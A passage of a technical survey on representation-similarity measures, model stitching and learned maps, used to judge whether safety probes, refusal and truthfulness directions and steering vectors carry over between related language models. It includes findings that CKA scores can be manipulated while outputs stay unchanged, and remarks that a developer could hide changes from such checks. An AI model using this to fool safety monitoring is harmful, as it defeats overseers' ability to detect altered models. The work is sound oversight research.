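$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{10000}{10001} \approx 0.9999$$

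Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA weights the match between each pair of principal components by the product of their variances. A feature with a hundredth of another's variance therefore gets a ten-thousandth of its weight. If the smaller feature is the safety feature and a layer loses it, CKA would fall by only one part in ten thousand, even though no probe can recover the feature from that layer.

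| Measure | Nothing lost | Small feature lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.9999 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent cut | 1 | 1 |
| $R^2$ for predicting the donor's activations from the recipient's | 1 | 0.990 |
| Procrustes distance, normalized | 0 | 0.020 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.5 |

SVCCA doesn't change, because the large feature explains 99.01 percent of the variance, so the method discards the small one before making the comparison. CCA does best here because it gives both features equal weight. That advantage mostly disappears in a real model, because losing one of 4,096 independent features would lower the mean correlation by about 0.0002.

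Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether low-variance components hold useful information in BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and after each deletion trained a new linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once a similarity measure rated it larger than the difference between two BERT models pretrained from different random starting points.

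CKA did not pass that threshold until 97 percent of the components were gone. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. Procrustes distance passed it at about 85 percent, with accuracy at 70 percent. PWCCA, a variant of CCA that weights the correlations by importance, passed it at about 55 percent, with accuracy at 75 percent. The threshold is lenient for transfer, because two separately pretrained BERT models differ far more than a model and its descendant usually do. An operator comparing close relatives could set a much lower threshold and might notice the loss sooner.

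### Low scores with a working probe

CKA can also fall when nothing relevant to the probe has changed. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the toy model's activations on all harmful prompts by 10 along the second coordinate. The copied probe has weights (1, 0), so every score stays the same, but CKA falls to 0.71.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this result. When some of the points in a set of activations are moved far enough in any direction, CKA between the original and altered sets approaches a limit that is usually low. To test this, they took a small image classifier's activations for 10,000 images, fitted linear boundaries between the classes, and moved a subset of the points in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA fell towards 0, while the same boundaries still classified both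 sets with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single image's activation had a similar effect, but only when it moved a long way.

The same researchers also trained the network to produce whatever CKA values they chose while keeping its outputs the same. They produced grids of CKA values that resembled a Christmas tree and a sword. Making all the layers look alike lowered the network's accuracy from 85.9 percent by 0.4 percentage points, and making them look as different as possible lowered it by 0.5. Csiszárik and colleagues had earlier inserted a linear layer into a trained network and pushed the CKA between the layer's input and output below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. The average CKA was 0.92 when they successfully joined separately trained networks of a similar design.

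Most of these cases were constructed deliberately, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. They advise more caution when the user does not know how a model was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet. Many of the descendant models a safety team might have to monitor fit that description. A developer could probably hide a change from a CKA check.

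### Tests against behaviour

Researchers have tested similarity measures against criteria independent of the scores, and the ranking has depended on the test. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random starting points, then tested how often each measure matched a layer with its counterpart in another network. Linear CKA was correct 99.3 percent of the time, linear regression 45.4 percent, and SVCCA at most 15.1 percent. This result helped make CKA the standard choice. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well.

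Ding and colleagues tested whether models that are further apart on a similarity measure also differ more in behaviour. They chose a reference model, measured every other model's distance from it, and computed the rank correlation between those distances and the differences in accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that the two orderings agree exactly.

Their most relevant test used 100 siblings, all fine-tuned from the same BERT model on the same data with different random seeds. The siblings performed alike on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on sentence pairs that share words without one implying the other. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation between measured dissimilarity and differences in this accuracy was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA, although the activations came only from ordinary examples. The measures therefore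 detected, with plenty of error, a difference between siblings that standard accuracy would have missed.

When the pretraining seed also varied, no measure scored above 0.24 on a test with antonyms or 0.12 on a test with numbers. Procrustes distance had the highest average across the language tests at 0.58, slightly above CKA at 0.56.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests resemble Ding's. Three others check whether models trained the same way score as more similar than models trained differently, for example on correct or random labels. The last checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers.

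No similarity measure ranked first across language, vision and graphs. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, and it did poorly on some of the language tests. One test checked whether a measure can separate models that rely on different shortcuts in the training data, which is close to what a safety team wants to know. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 out of 1 on this test, while the best measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. CKA scored 1.00 on the same kind of test for an image model.

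Small choices in preparing the activations also affected the scores. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance, identical except that one first scales each set of activations to the same overall size. On BERT models trained with correct or random labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. An operator should therefore report how the activations were prepared along with the score, and should not assume that overall size is irrelevant.

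Neither benchmark copied a probe from one model to another. Both mostly used models that are small by current standards, though *ReSi* includes one language model with 1.7 billion parameters. *ReSi* also covered only final layers. The results of both benchmarks are a reason to distrust any single similarity score, but they don't settle how well the scores predict the transfer of safety tools, which a later section covers.

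### Testing whether the model uses what matches

All the measures so far are correlational: they compare activations without checking what either model does with them. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, proposes a causal alternative. It learns a rotation for each model, with a scaling factor, so that the information relevant to some behaviour ends up in the same few coordinates in both. It then replaces those coordinates in one model with the other model's values and lets the first model continue. With $h_R$ for the recipient's activation on one input and $h_D$ for the donor's on another, the edited activation is

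$$h' = Q_R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_R h_R + D\,Q_D h_D\big)$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the shared coordinates. If the two models share a count of objects, for example, the recipient should go on to produce the number of items that the donor had counted. The share of such predictions that come true measures the similarity.

Grant mainly tested small networks on counting tasks, and found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task. The method also detected misalignment in versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic. It takes more compute than CKA because it requires training the rotations and running both models. Someone also has to specify which behaviour should change.

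### Which measure for which question

An operator deciding whether a tool can move unchanged needs a measure that responds to rotation, which rules out CKA. If labelled prompts are available, the natural choice is the cosine between the donor's and recipient's directions. If not, the operator can compare the plain difference $\lVert X - Y \rVert_F^2$ with the Procrustes distance, which is the error left after the best rotation. If the rotation barely reduces the error, rotating the tool will probably help little, although the average could still hide a change in one small direction.

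If direct copying looks doubtful, Procrustes distance can test whether a rotation would be enough. The operator should measure the error on prompts that weren't used to fit the rotation, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters and can easily overfit a few thousand prompts. For the same reason, $R^2$ on new prompts is more informative than CCA when testing a general linear map.

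A regression can also use the recipient's activations to predict only the donor's probe score, rather than all of the donor's activations. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, if the probe reads the small feature, this regression would give an $R^2$ of 0, whereas the regression on all activations gave 0.990. After the 90-degree rotation, it would give 1, correctly indicating that the information is still there. This regression needs no labels, but a high $R^2$ can mislead if the probe's score mostly reflects something other than safety, such as a prompt's topic.

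CKA is still useful for finding which recipient layer corresponds to a donor layer, for example after a developer has inserted new layers. But it cannot distinguish drift from erasure, so the operator needs a retrained probe for that. Steering also requires running the later layers on transferred activations, as Grant's method does and as model stitching does more simply.

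## Stitching models together and mapping one model's activations into another's

Model stitching runs parts of two models as one network. The early layers of model A process the input, a small trained layer translates the result, and the late layers of model B finish the computation. If the combination performs nearly as well as B alone, B's late layers can use what A's early layers compute. The translating layer is usually an affine map, and the same kind of learned map can carry a probe or steering vector from one model to another.

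### The stitched network

Write $A_{\le \ell}$ for A's layers up to layer $\ell$, and $B_{>m}$ for B's layers after layer $m$. The stitched network is

$$F(x) = B_{>m}\big(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big), \qquad s(h) = Mh + c$$

Researchers freeze both models and fit only the matrix $M$ and the offset $c$. The stitching penalty is the drop in performance, $\mathcal{L}(F) - \mathcal{L}(B)$. If B misclassifies 8 percent of images and the stitched network misclassifies 10 percent, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The penalty is negative if A's early layers are better than the ones they replace.

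A stitching layer is needed because the test would otherwise fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. The layer has to be simple, since a very flexible one could learn the task itself, and the test might then succeed whatever A computes. To check for this, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched the early layers of an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they also retrained the late layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

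### Experiments on image classifiers

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, joining halves of image classifiers through a layer that applied the same linear map at every position in the image. Csiszárik and colleagues recount that these hybrids often approached the accuracy of the original networks. Early layers could even come from a network trained on a different task. For example, some early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, which recognizes objects.

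Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers from different random starting points and stitched them at every layer. The stitched networks' error rates were at most about 3 percentage points higher than the originals'. Stitching networks that had learned their features without labels into networks trained on labels raised error by up to about 5 points. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while error never rose by more than 3 points.

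Unlike CKA, stitching can also show which of two models has the better features. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but layers from the narrow network did not improve the wide one.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer. Direct matching uses the same least-squares fit as the learned maps described earlier and doesn't involve B's late layers. Task-loss matching runs the whole stitched network and adjusts the stitching layer to make the final outputs as accurate as possible. On ResNet-20, an image classifier, task-loss matching restored nearly all of B's accuracy at most layers and 80 percent of it at the worst one. Direct matching did clearly worse and failed almost completely at several layers. Task-loss matching became the usual choice for measuring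 similarity.

### Stitches that succeed for the wrong reason

A stitching layer trained on a task needs to preserve only the information the task uses. Suppose A and B are copies of the same model, with width 2. The model's late layers classify film reviews by the sign of the first coordinate, while the second coordinate records whether the text is harmful. The correct map from A to B is the identity, but $M = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0)$ gives exactly the same classifications, even though it makes the first coordinate ten times too large and deletes the harmfulness feature. It would map a steering vector along the second coordinate to zero.

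Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, reported that small networks could reach high accuracy even when the stitch joined distant layers, an early sign of trouble. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found a more basic failure when they stitched networks to themselves. They used ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each layer should match itself best, because using the identity map as the stitch leaves the network unchanged. They also checked how often each method matched a layer with its counterpart in another network of the same design.

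| Method | Finds the same layer, convolutional | Finds the same layer, transformer | Finds the counterpart, convolutional | Finds the counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by fitting error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

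Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to a different layer than to itself, even though training had started from the direct-matching solution. For transformers, it found a layer's counterpart 10 percent of the time, close to the 8 percent expected from guessing among 12 layers.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the task-trained stitch was producing unusual activations that happened to lead to the right answers. To test this, they trained a detector for each layer to recognize activations that the layer does not normally receive. In most cases, the detector completely separated the task-trained stitch's activations from normal ones, even though the stitched network was accurate. With direct matching, the stitches that worked well also produced normal-looking activations.

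A stitch trained with task-loss matching can succeed by exploiting unusual activations, so the two layers may represent different things even when it works. If it fails despite that freedom, that is good evidence that the layers are incompatible.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, as well as models trained for entirely different tasks on different kinds of data. Even clustered random noise worked as input to the late layers of networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet photographs.

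Stitching can work on clustered noise because an affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten chosen points, as long as the centres do not lie in too small a subspace. If each cluster stands for one class, the stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a place that B's late layers label correctly. The stitched network can then score well even though the noise carries no information about the image except its class.

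### Alternatives to training on the task

Direct matching partly avoids this problem because the translated activation has to resemble B's real one in every coordinate. Balogh and Jelasity tested direct matching with the method of Ding and colleagues, which checks whether differences in a similarity score track differences in the accuracy of a linear probe. Across 12 tests on image classifiers, the rank correlation for direct matching, scored by accuracy, was between 0.86 and 0.98. The correlation for CKA fell as low as 0.63, and Procrustes distance had no significant correlation in one test.

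But direct matching has the opposite weakness. It penalizes errors in directions that B's late layers ignore, and it may tolerate small errors in directions to which they are very sensitive. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, define an intermediate objective that also compares what happens in the layers after the stitch:

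$$\sum_{l=m}^{k-1} C_l \, \frac{\lVert B_{m \to l}\big(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big) - B_{\le l}(x) \rVert}{\lVert B_{\le l}(x) \rVert}$$

Here $k$ is the number of layers in B, and $B_{m \to l}$ applies B's layers $m+1$ through $l$. The first term, where $l = m$, is direct matching. The other terms train the stitched network to reproduce B's activations at every later layer before the output. By default, the weights $C_l$ are equal and sum to 1.

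This objective did not solve the problem. Athanasiadis and colleagues added coloured pixels to images so that the colour revealed the class. Neither model had seen such pixels in training, so neither should have relied on them. Yet the stitching layer learned to use the pixels with every objective tested, including direct matching.

They therefore changed the training inputs. For each image $x$, they started from random noise and adjusted it until A's early layers gave it almost the same activation as $x$. They then trained the stitching layer to reproduce B's behaviour on these synthetic images and tested it on ordinary ones. If A and B rely on the same cues, B responds to the synthetic image much as it does to the original, and the learned translation carries over. The translation fails if B relies on something A doesn't use, because B then responds differently to the two images.

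The method greatly reduced the use of coloured pixels. It also distinguished a normal classifier from one that had learned to rely on those pixels, whereas ordinary stitching had given high similarity scores in the deep layers. The researchers note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check these scores against. They tested only image classifiers, and text would probably be harder because words cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts.

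### What a successful stitch proves about a safety tool

A low penalty proves that B's late layers can perform the tested task using A's information, but not that the mapping preserves a safety feature. In the film-review example, the penalty is zero even though the mapping deletes the harmfulness feature.

A language model's usual task is predicting the next token, which requires many more features than classifying images into ten classes. The film-review failure is therefore less likely, but the penalty is still an average over ordinary text. If harmful content accounts for one token in a thousand and the map raises the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.002. Operators should therefore measure the penalty separately on text that contains the property of interest.

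The direction of the stitch also affects which interventions it can test. If A is the donor and B the recipient, a stitch from A to B tests the map that a steering vector needs and runs B's late layers, which have to respond to the vector. A probe needs the map from B to A and uses no late layers, so a good stitch from A to B is weak evidence that a probe will work. To test a probe, the operator should fit the map from B to A and run A's probe on its output.

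One can also test steering inside the stitched network. Because the stitching layer is affine,

$$s(h + \alpha v) = s(h) + \alpha M v$$

so adding the vector $v$ before the stitch has the same effect as adding the translated vector $Mv$ after it. If B's late layers then refuse harmful requests more often, they can respond to the translated vector. The recipient's own early layers still produce somewhat different activations from the stitch, so the operator has to repeat the test in the complete recipient. An ordinary stitching test adds no vector at all. Its penalty covers only unedited activations, whereas steering deliberately moves them away from their usual values.

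A probe or steering vector may still transfer between two models even if stitching them together fails. It uses only one direction in activation space, and a map that distorts much of an activation may still map that direction accurately.

### Affine maps between language models

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between language models of different sizes within three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They chose a layer in the smaller model and used SVCCA to find the most similar layer in the larger one. They then ran both models on 180,000 samples of web text and fitted an upward map $T_\uparrow$ and a downward map $T_\downarrow$ together. With $h_A$ for the smaller model's activation and $h_B$ for the larger one's, they minimized

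$$\begin{aligned} &\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A\big) \\ &+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B\big) \end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction. The last two, with $\alpha = 1$, push the maps to undo each other. Training on next-token prediction would have cost more, because it requires running the late layers and computing gradients through them.

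The researchers then measured how well each stitched model predicted the next token. The percentages in the table are for its loss relative to that of the model that supplies the late layers.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
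| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (under +1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Most of these losses are not very close to the original models', although Chen and colleagues describe them as close. All six one-way stitches predicted text worse than either model alone, though the loss for the stitch from GPT-2 small into medium was only 0.01 higher than GPT-2 small's. In the worst case, from Gemma 2B into 9B, the loss rose by 0.92, so the probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average (geometric mean).

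The round trips worked much better, but training had optimized for them directly. They show that the downward map can recover what the upward map encoded, but not that the other model's late layers can use that information.

### Moving autoencoders and probes

A sparse autoencoder transfers in three steps. The operator maps the large model's activation down, runs the small model's autoencoder on it, and maps the reconstruction back up. Since both maps are affine, the three steps collapse into a single new autoencoder. Write activations as rows, with $T_\uparrow(h) = hP_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$ and $T_\downarrow(h) = hP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$. The original autoencoder computes

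$$\sigma(hW_e + b_e)\,W_d + b_d$$

where $\sigma$ keeps only a few active features. The new weights are

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

Without further training, the results were mediocre. The Gemma autoencoder left 21 percent of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and 42 percent after transfer to the 9B model. The unexplained share rose from 17 to 52 percent for Pythia and from 11 to 39 percent for GPT-2. One reason is that the transferred autoencoder can detect only as many independent directions as the small model has coordinates.

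The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, Chen and colleagues needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to reach about 90 percent explained variance than when they started from random weights. That figure includes the computation used to fit the maps, which was about one percent of that used in a full autoencoder training run.

In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, and called a feature structural if it was active in all versions. A feature for harmful content is probably tied to meaning, so its transfer would be harder to predict.

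Probes transferred better than autoencoders. For each of eight classification tasks, the researchers trained a probe on the 70M Pythia model's activations, then applied it to the 160M model's activations mapped into the smaller model's space. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that read only a few autoencoder features worked reasonably well without retraining on most tasks, but poorly on those involving programming code and language identification. Retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy, so the features still carried the relevant information.

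### Steering that depends on the language

Chen and colleagues tested steering on Gemma 2B and 9B. They computed vectors that made a model answer in a particular European language, transferred them in both directions between the models, and tried them on 163 prompts that did not ask for that language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for seven of the 20 languages.

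| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Estonian | 28 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 2B model answered in the target language 54 percent of the time with its own vectors and 29 percent of the time with vectors mapped from the 9B model. The German vector kept almost all of its effect after mapping, while the Estonian and Latvian vectors kept almost none. An operator who tested only German would have missed these failures.

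Vectors for languages more common in the web text tended to transfer better, so the failures were probably not random. Minimizing a map's average error on mostly English text does little to make it accurate for rare languages, though the two models may also represent those languages less similarly.

The 9B model's own French vector produced French only 9 percent of the time, while the 2B model's vector produced it 69 percent of the time. Portuguese, Italian and Dutch followed the same pattern. When a recipient model's own vector has a weak effect, the vector may therefore be a poor estimate, and the model's late layers may still respond to a better one.

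Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions of the two models. The researchers suspect the chat template was responsible. They had computed the vectors at the last token of the prompt, after special markers for the conversation's turns, but the text used to fit the maps had no such markers. The same problem could affect refusal directions, since Arditi and colleagues chose theirs from the template tokens after the instruction. Anyone fitting a map for a chat model should probably include text in its chat format.

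### A safety direction moved with benign data

If rare concepts transfer badly, a map fitted on harmless prompts might lose a direction related to harm. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that can call tools, such as functions that update a record or send a message. The models received harmful workplace requests, including one to screen out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A response counted as a violation if it proposed a valid tool call that would advance the harmful request, even if its text refused. The tools did not run.

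The researchers sampled four responses to each input and recorded the share $z_i$ that were violations. In simplified form, their direction is

$$\tilde{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar{z})\, h(x_i)$$

scaled to length 1, where $\bar{z}$ is the average share. Inputs that produced more violations than average pull the direction towards their activations, and the others push it away. The researchers computed this sum separately for five languages and added the results. Subtracting the direction at one layer should then reduce violations.

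They moved the direction from a smaller model to a larger one in three families: Qwen3.5 (9B to 27B), Ministral 3 (8B to 14B) and Llama 3.1 (8B to 70B). To fit each map, they ran both models on 1,024 benign tool-use prompts and reduced each model's activations to their 256 largest principal components. They then used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict one set from the other. This step used no harmful prompts or violation labels. They rescaled the mapped direction to length 1 and compared it with a direction estimated from the larger model's responses.

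| Recipient | Violations without steering | Violations with moved direction | Change, moved direction | Change, recipient's own direction | Benign tool use, moved direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 18.6% | 10.9% | −7.65 points | −2.76 points | −0.77 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.15 points | −29.92 points | 0.00 points |

Qwen is missing because it produced no relevant tool calls on the scenarios used to choose the steering strength, so there were none to reduce. The benign tool-use score is accuracy on 914 ordinary tasks that require a tool. It declined only slightly, partly because the selection procedure rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on a separate set of such tasks by more than 5 points.

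The moved direction did better than the recipient's own in both models, but the comparison for Ministral is misleading because the selection procedure gave the moved direction a strength of −1 and the recipient's own only −0.25. When Bonás and colleagues applied both at −1, the recipient's own direction reduced violations by 10.54 points, more than the moved one, though it also lowered benign accuracy by 3.39 points. For Llama, where the strengths were equal, the moved direction did better by about 5 points, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.08 to 12.40.

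Language models assigned all the labels, and the measured size of the effect also depends on which model was the judge. For Llama 70B, the reduction was 38.62 points by Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels and 12.38 by Grok 4.5's. These two judges disagreed on 59 percent of the 952 responses that contained candidate tool calls. However, Grok also labeled far fewer violations before steering. By the labels of all three judges, including the main one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, steering removed about 70 percent of violations, so the evidence for a substantial reduction is stronger than the raw disagreement suggests.

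It is less clear that the direction represents harm specifically. Random directions of the same strength changed violation rates by at most 1.63 points, but a direction fitted to whether Llama called any tool reduced them by 28.41 points. A direction fitted after shuffling the violation labels between groups of scenarios also reduced them, by 17.55 points. Part of the moved direction's effect may therefore come from a general reluctance to call tools on requests like these. If so, that reluctance did not extend to ordinary tasks, where Llama's accuracy did not change.

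The moved direction removed a larger share of violations in Llama than in Ministral, even though the Llama map was less accurate. On new benign prompts, the Llama map had a normalized squared error of 0.595, more than twice Ministral's 0.252. The components the Llama map used contained 42 percent of the original direction's squared length, compared with 59 percent for Ministral. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a map can predict activations badly and still transfer a useful steering vector.

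Even with the benign map, Bonás and colleagues used labelled responses from each recipient to choose the layer and tested the recipient on harmful requests to choose the strength. An operator who has already collected those labels could estimate a direction in the recipient directly, which limits how much work moving one saves. They tested the moved directions only on proposed tool calls. In a separate benchmark where tools ran in simulated environments, they tested only the smaller models, using directions estimated in those same models. Steering reduced harmful outcomes in Llama 8B from 59.5 to about 42 percent of tasks in that benchmark, but had no clear effect in Ministral 8B.

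## Which safety directions survive the step from base model to assistant

If safety tools still worked after post-training, a developer could build them once on a base model and copy them into every assistant made from it. Researchers call this forward transfer, and the reverse, from assistant to base model, backward transfer. In tests so far, truthfulness directions transfer forward almost without loss. Refusal directions usually transfer backward but often fail to transfer forward, and researchers have not settled why.

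### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues concluded from experiments on chat models that refusal depends on one direction, but Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found several in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including refusing to help with a crime, declining a request that lacks necessary information, and turning down a question that treats the model as a person. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

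Yet adding any of the 11 vectors had nearly the same effect on the model's refusal rate. At higher strengths, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of vector mostly affected the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to one style or subject. The strongest settings made the model refuse almost everything, which could hide some differences between the vectors. Still, a low cosine between a base model's refusal direction and an assistant's does not prove that copying will fail.

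### An early test in Llama 2

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested forward transfer with vectors built from multiple-choice questions. Each question had two answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite. The researchers appended the letter of one answer or the other to the question and recorded the activation at that letter. With $q_i$ for a question and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the two letters, the steering vector is

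$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(q_i, a_i^+) - h(q_i, a_i^-)\big)$$

The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so most question-specific content cancels out. The researchers built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to oneself).

They then compared vectors from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors fell in later layers, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. When they added the base model's vectors to the chat model, the effect transferred significantly, especially between layers 10 and 15. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback changed the representations less in the layers where the similarity peaked.

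However, steering the chat model with its own vectors also worked best at these layers, with the largest effect around layer 13. The model's activations for refusing and complying answers first separated clearly at layer 10, and a vector from layer 13 lost much of its effect when added at about layer 17 or later. Base vectors may therefore have transferred at these layers partly because any steering vector works there. Panickssery and colleagues also describe the transfer for all seven behaviours together, and they appear to have measured it on multiple-choice questions, as in their other comparisons of layers.

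### Truthfulness directions transfer forward

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of base models and assistants in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To study truthfulness, they used simple statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements and used it as both a probe and a steering vector. In each test, they computed this direction from five datasets and evaluated it on a sixth.

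The truthfulness directions of Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained descendants had high cosines with one another. To test steering, the researchers asked the model whether a statement was true and compared the probabilities of the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE". Write $P$ for the average difference between these probabilities before steering and $\tilde{P}$ for the difference afterwards. For false statements, the intervention effect is

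$$\frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

This measures how much of the largest possible change steering achieves. If a model gives "TRUE" a probability of 10 percent and "FALSE" 90 percent, $P$ is −0.8. If steering changes these to 80 and 20 percent, $\tilde{P}$ is 0.6 and the effect is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. A corresponding formula applies when steering makes the model call true statements false.

The table compares the instruct model's own directions with those copied from the base model.

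| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own | Probe accuracy, from base | Steering effect, own | Steering effect, from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

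The copied probes averaged 93.2 percent accuracy, compared with 92.7 percent for the instruct model's own probes. The copied steering vectors had an average effect of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the instruct model's own. Results were similar for a version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning, where copied probes were at most 0.4 points less accurate than the model's own. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, copied probes were at most 0.2 points less accurate, and copied steering vectors worked at least as well as the instruct model's own on every dataset.

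For this property, direct copying works for both reading and steering. But the experiment covers only simple factual claims that the model judges in one word. It does not show that a copied direction would detect a model that knowingly misleads a user, or that it would make a model's longer answers more truthful.

### Refusal directions mostly do not

For refusal, Du and colleagues computed a vector in each model by Arditi's method, including its search over layers and token positions. They added a vector while the model answered 100 harmless prompts, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The last column of the table shows the increase in refusals from adding the base model's vector, as a share of the increase from adding the recipient's own vector.

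| Recipient | Refusals, no steering | Refusals, own vector | Refusals, base model's vector | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1% | 59% | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% | 10% |

A refusal vector from Tülu 3 SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model, made Llama's instruct model refuse 98 percent of the harmless prompts, almost as many as the instruct model's own vector did. Researchers outside Meta trained Tülu 3 SFT from Llama's base model, so it is a sibling of Meta's instruct model, not an earlier stage of it. Refusal vectors from two separate post-training efforts therefore work in the instruct model, while the base model's vector does not. A later section covers steering with vectors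 from sibling models.

In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to the refusal directions of both descendants. Part of the difference may come from where the researchers measured each direction. All three vectors come from layer 11, but the search chose the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the supervised model and the last in the instruct model. The text around the instruction also differed, because base models have no official chat template. In Qwen and Gemma, however, the search chose the same layer and the last token in both versions, and the base vectors still transferred poorly.

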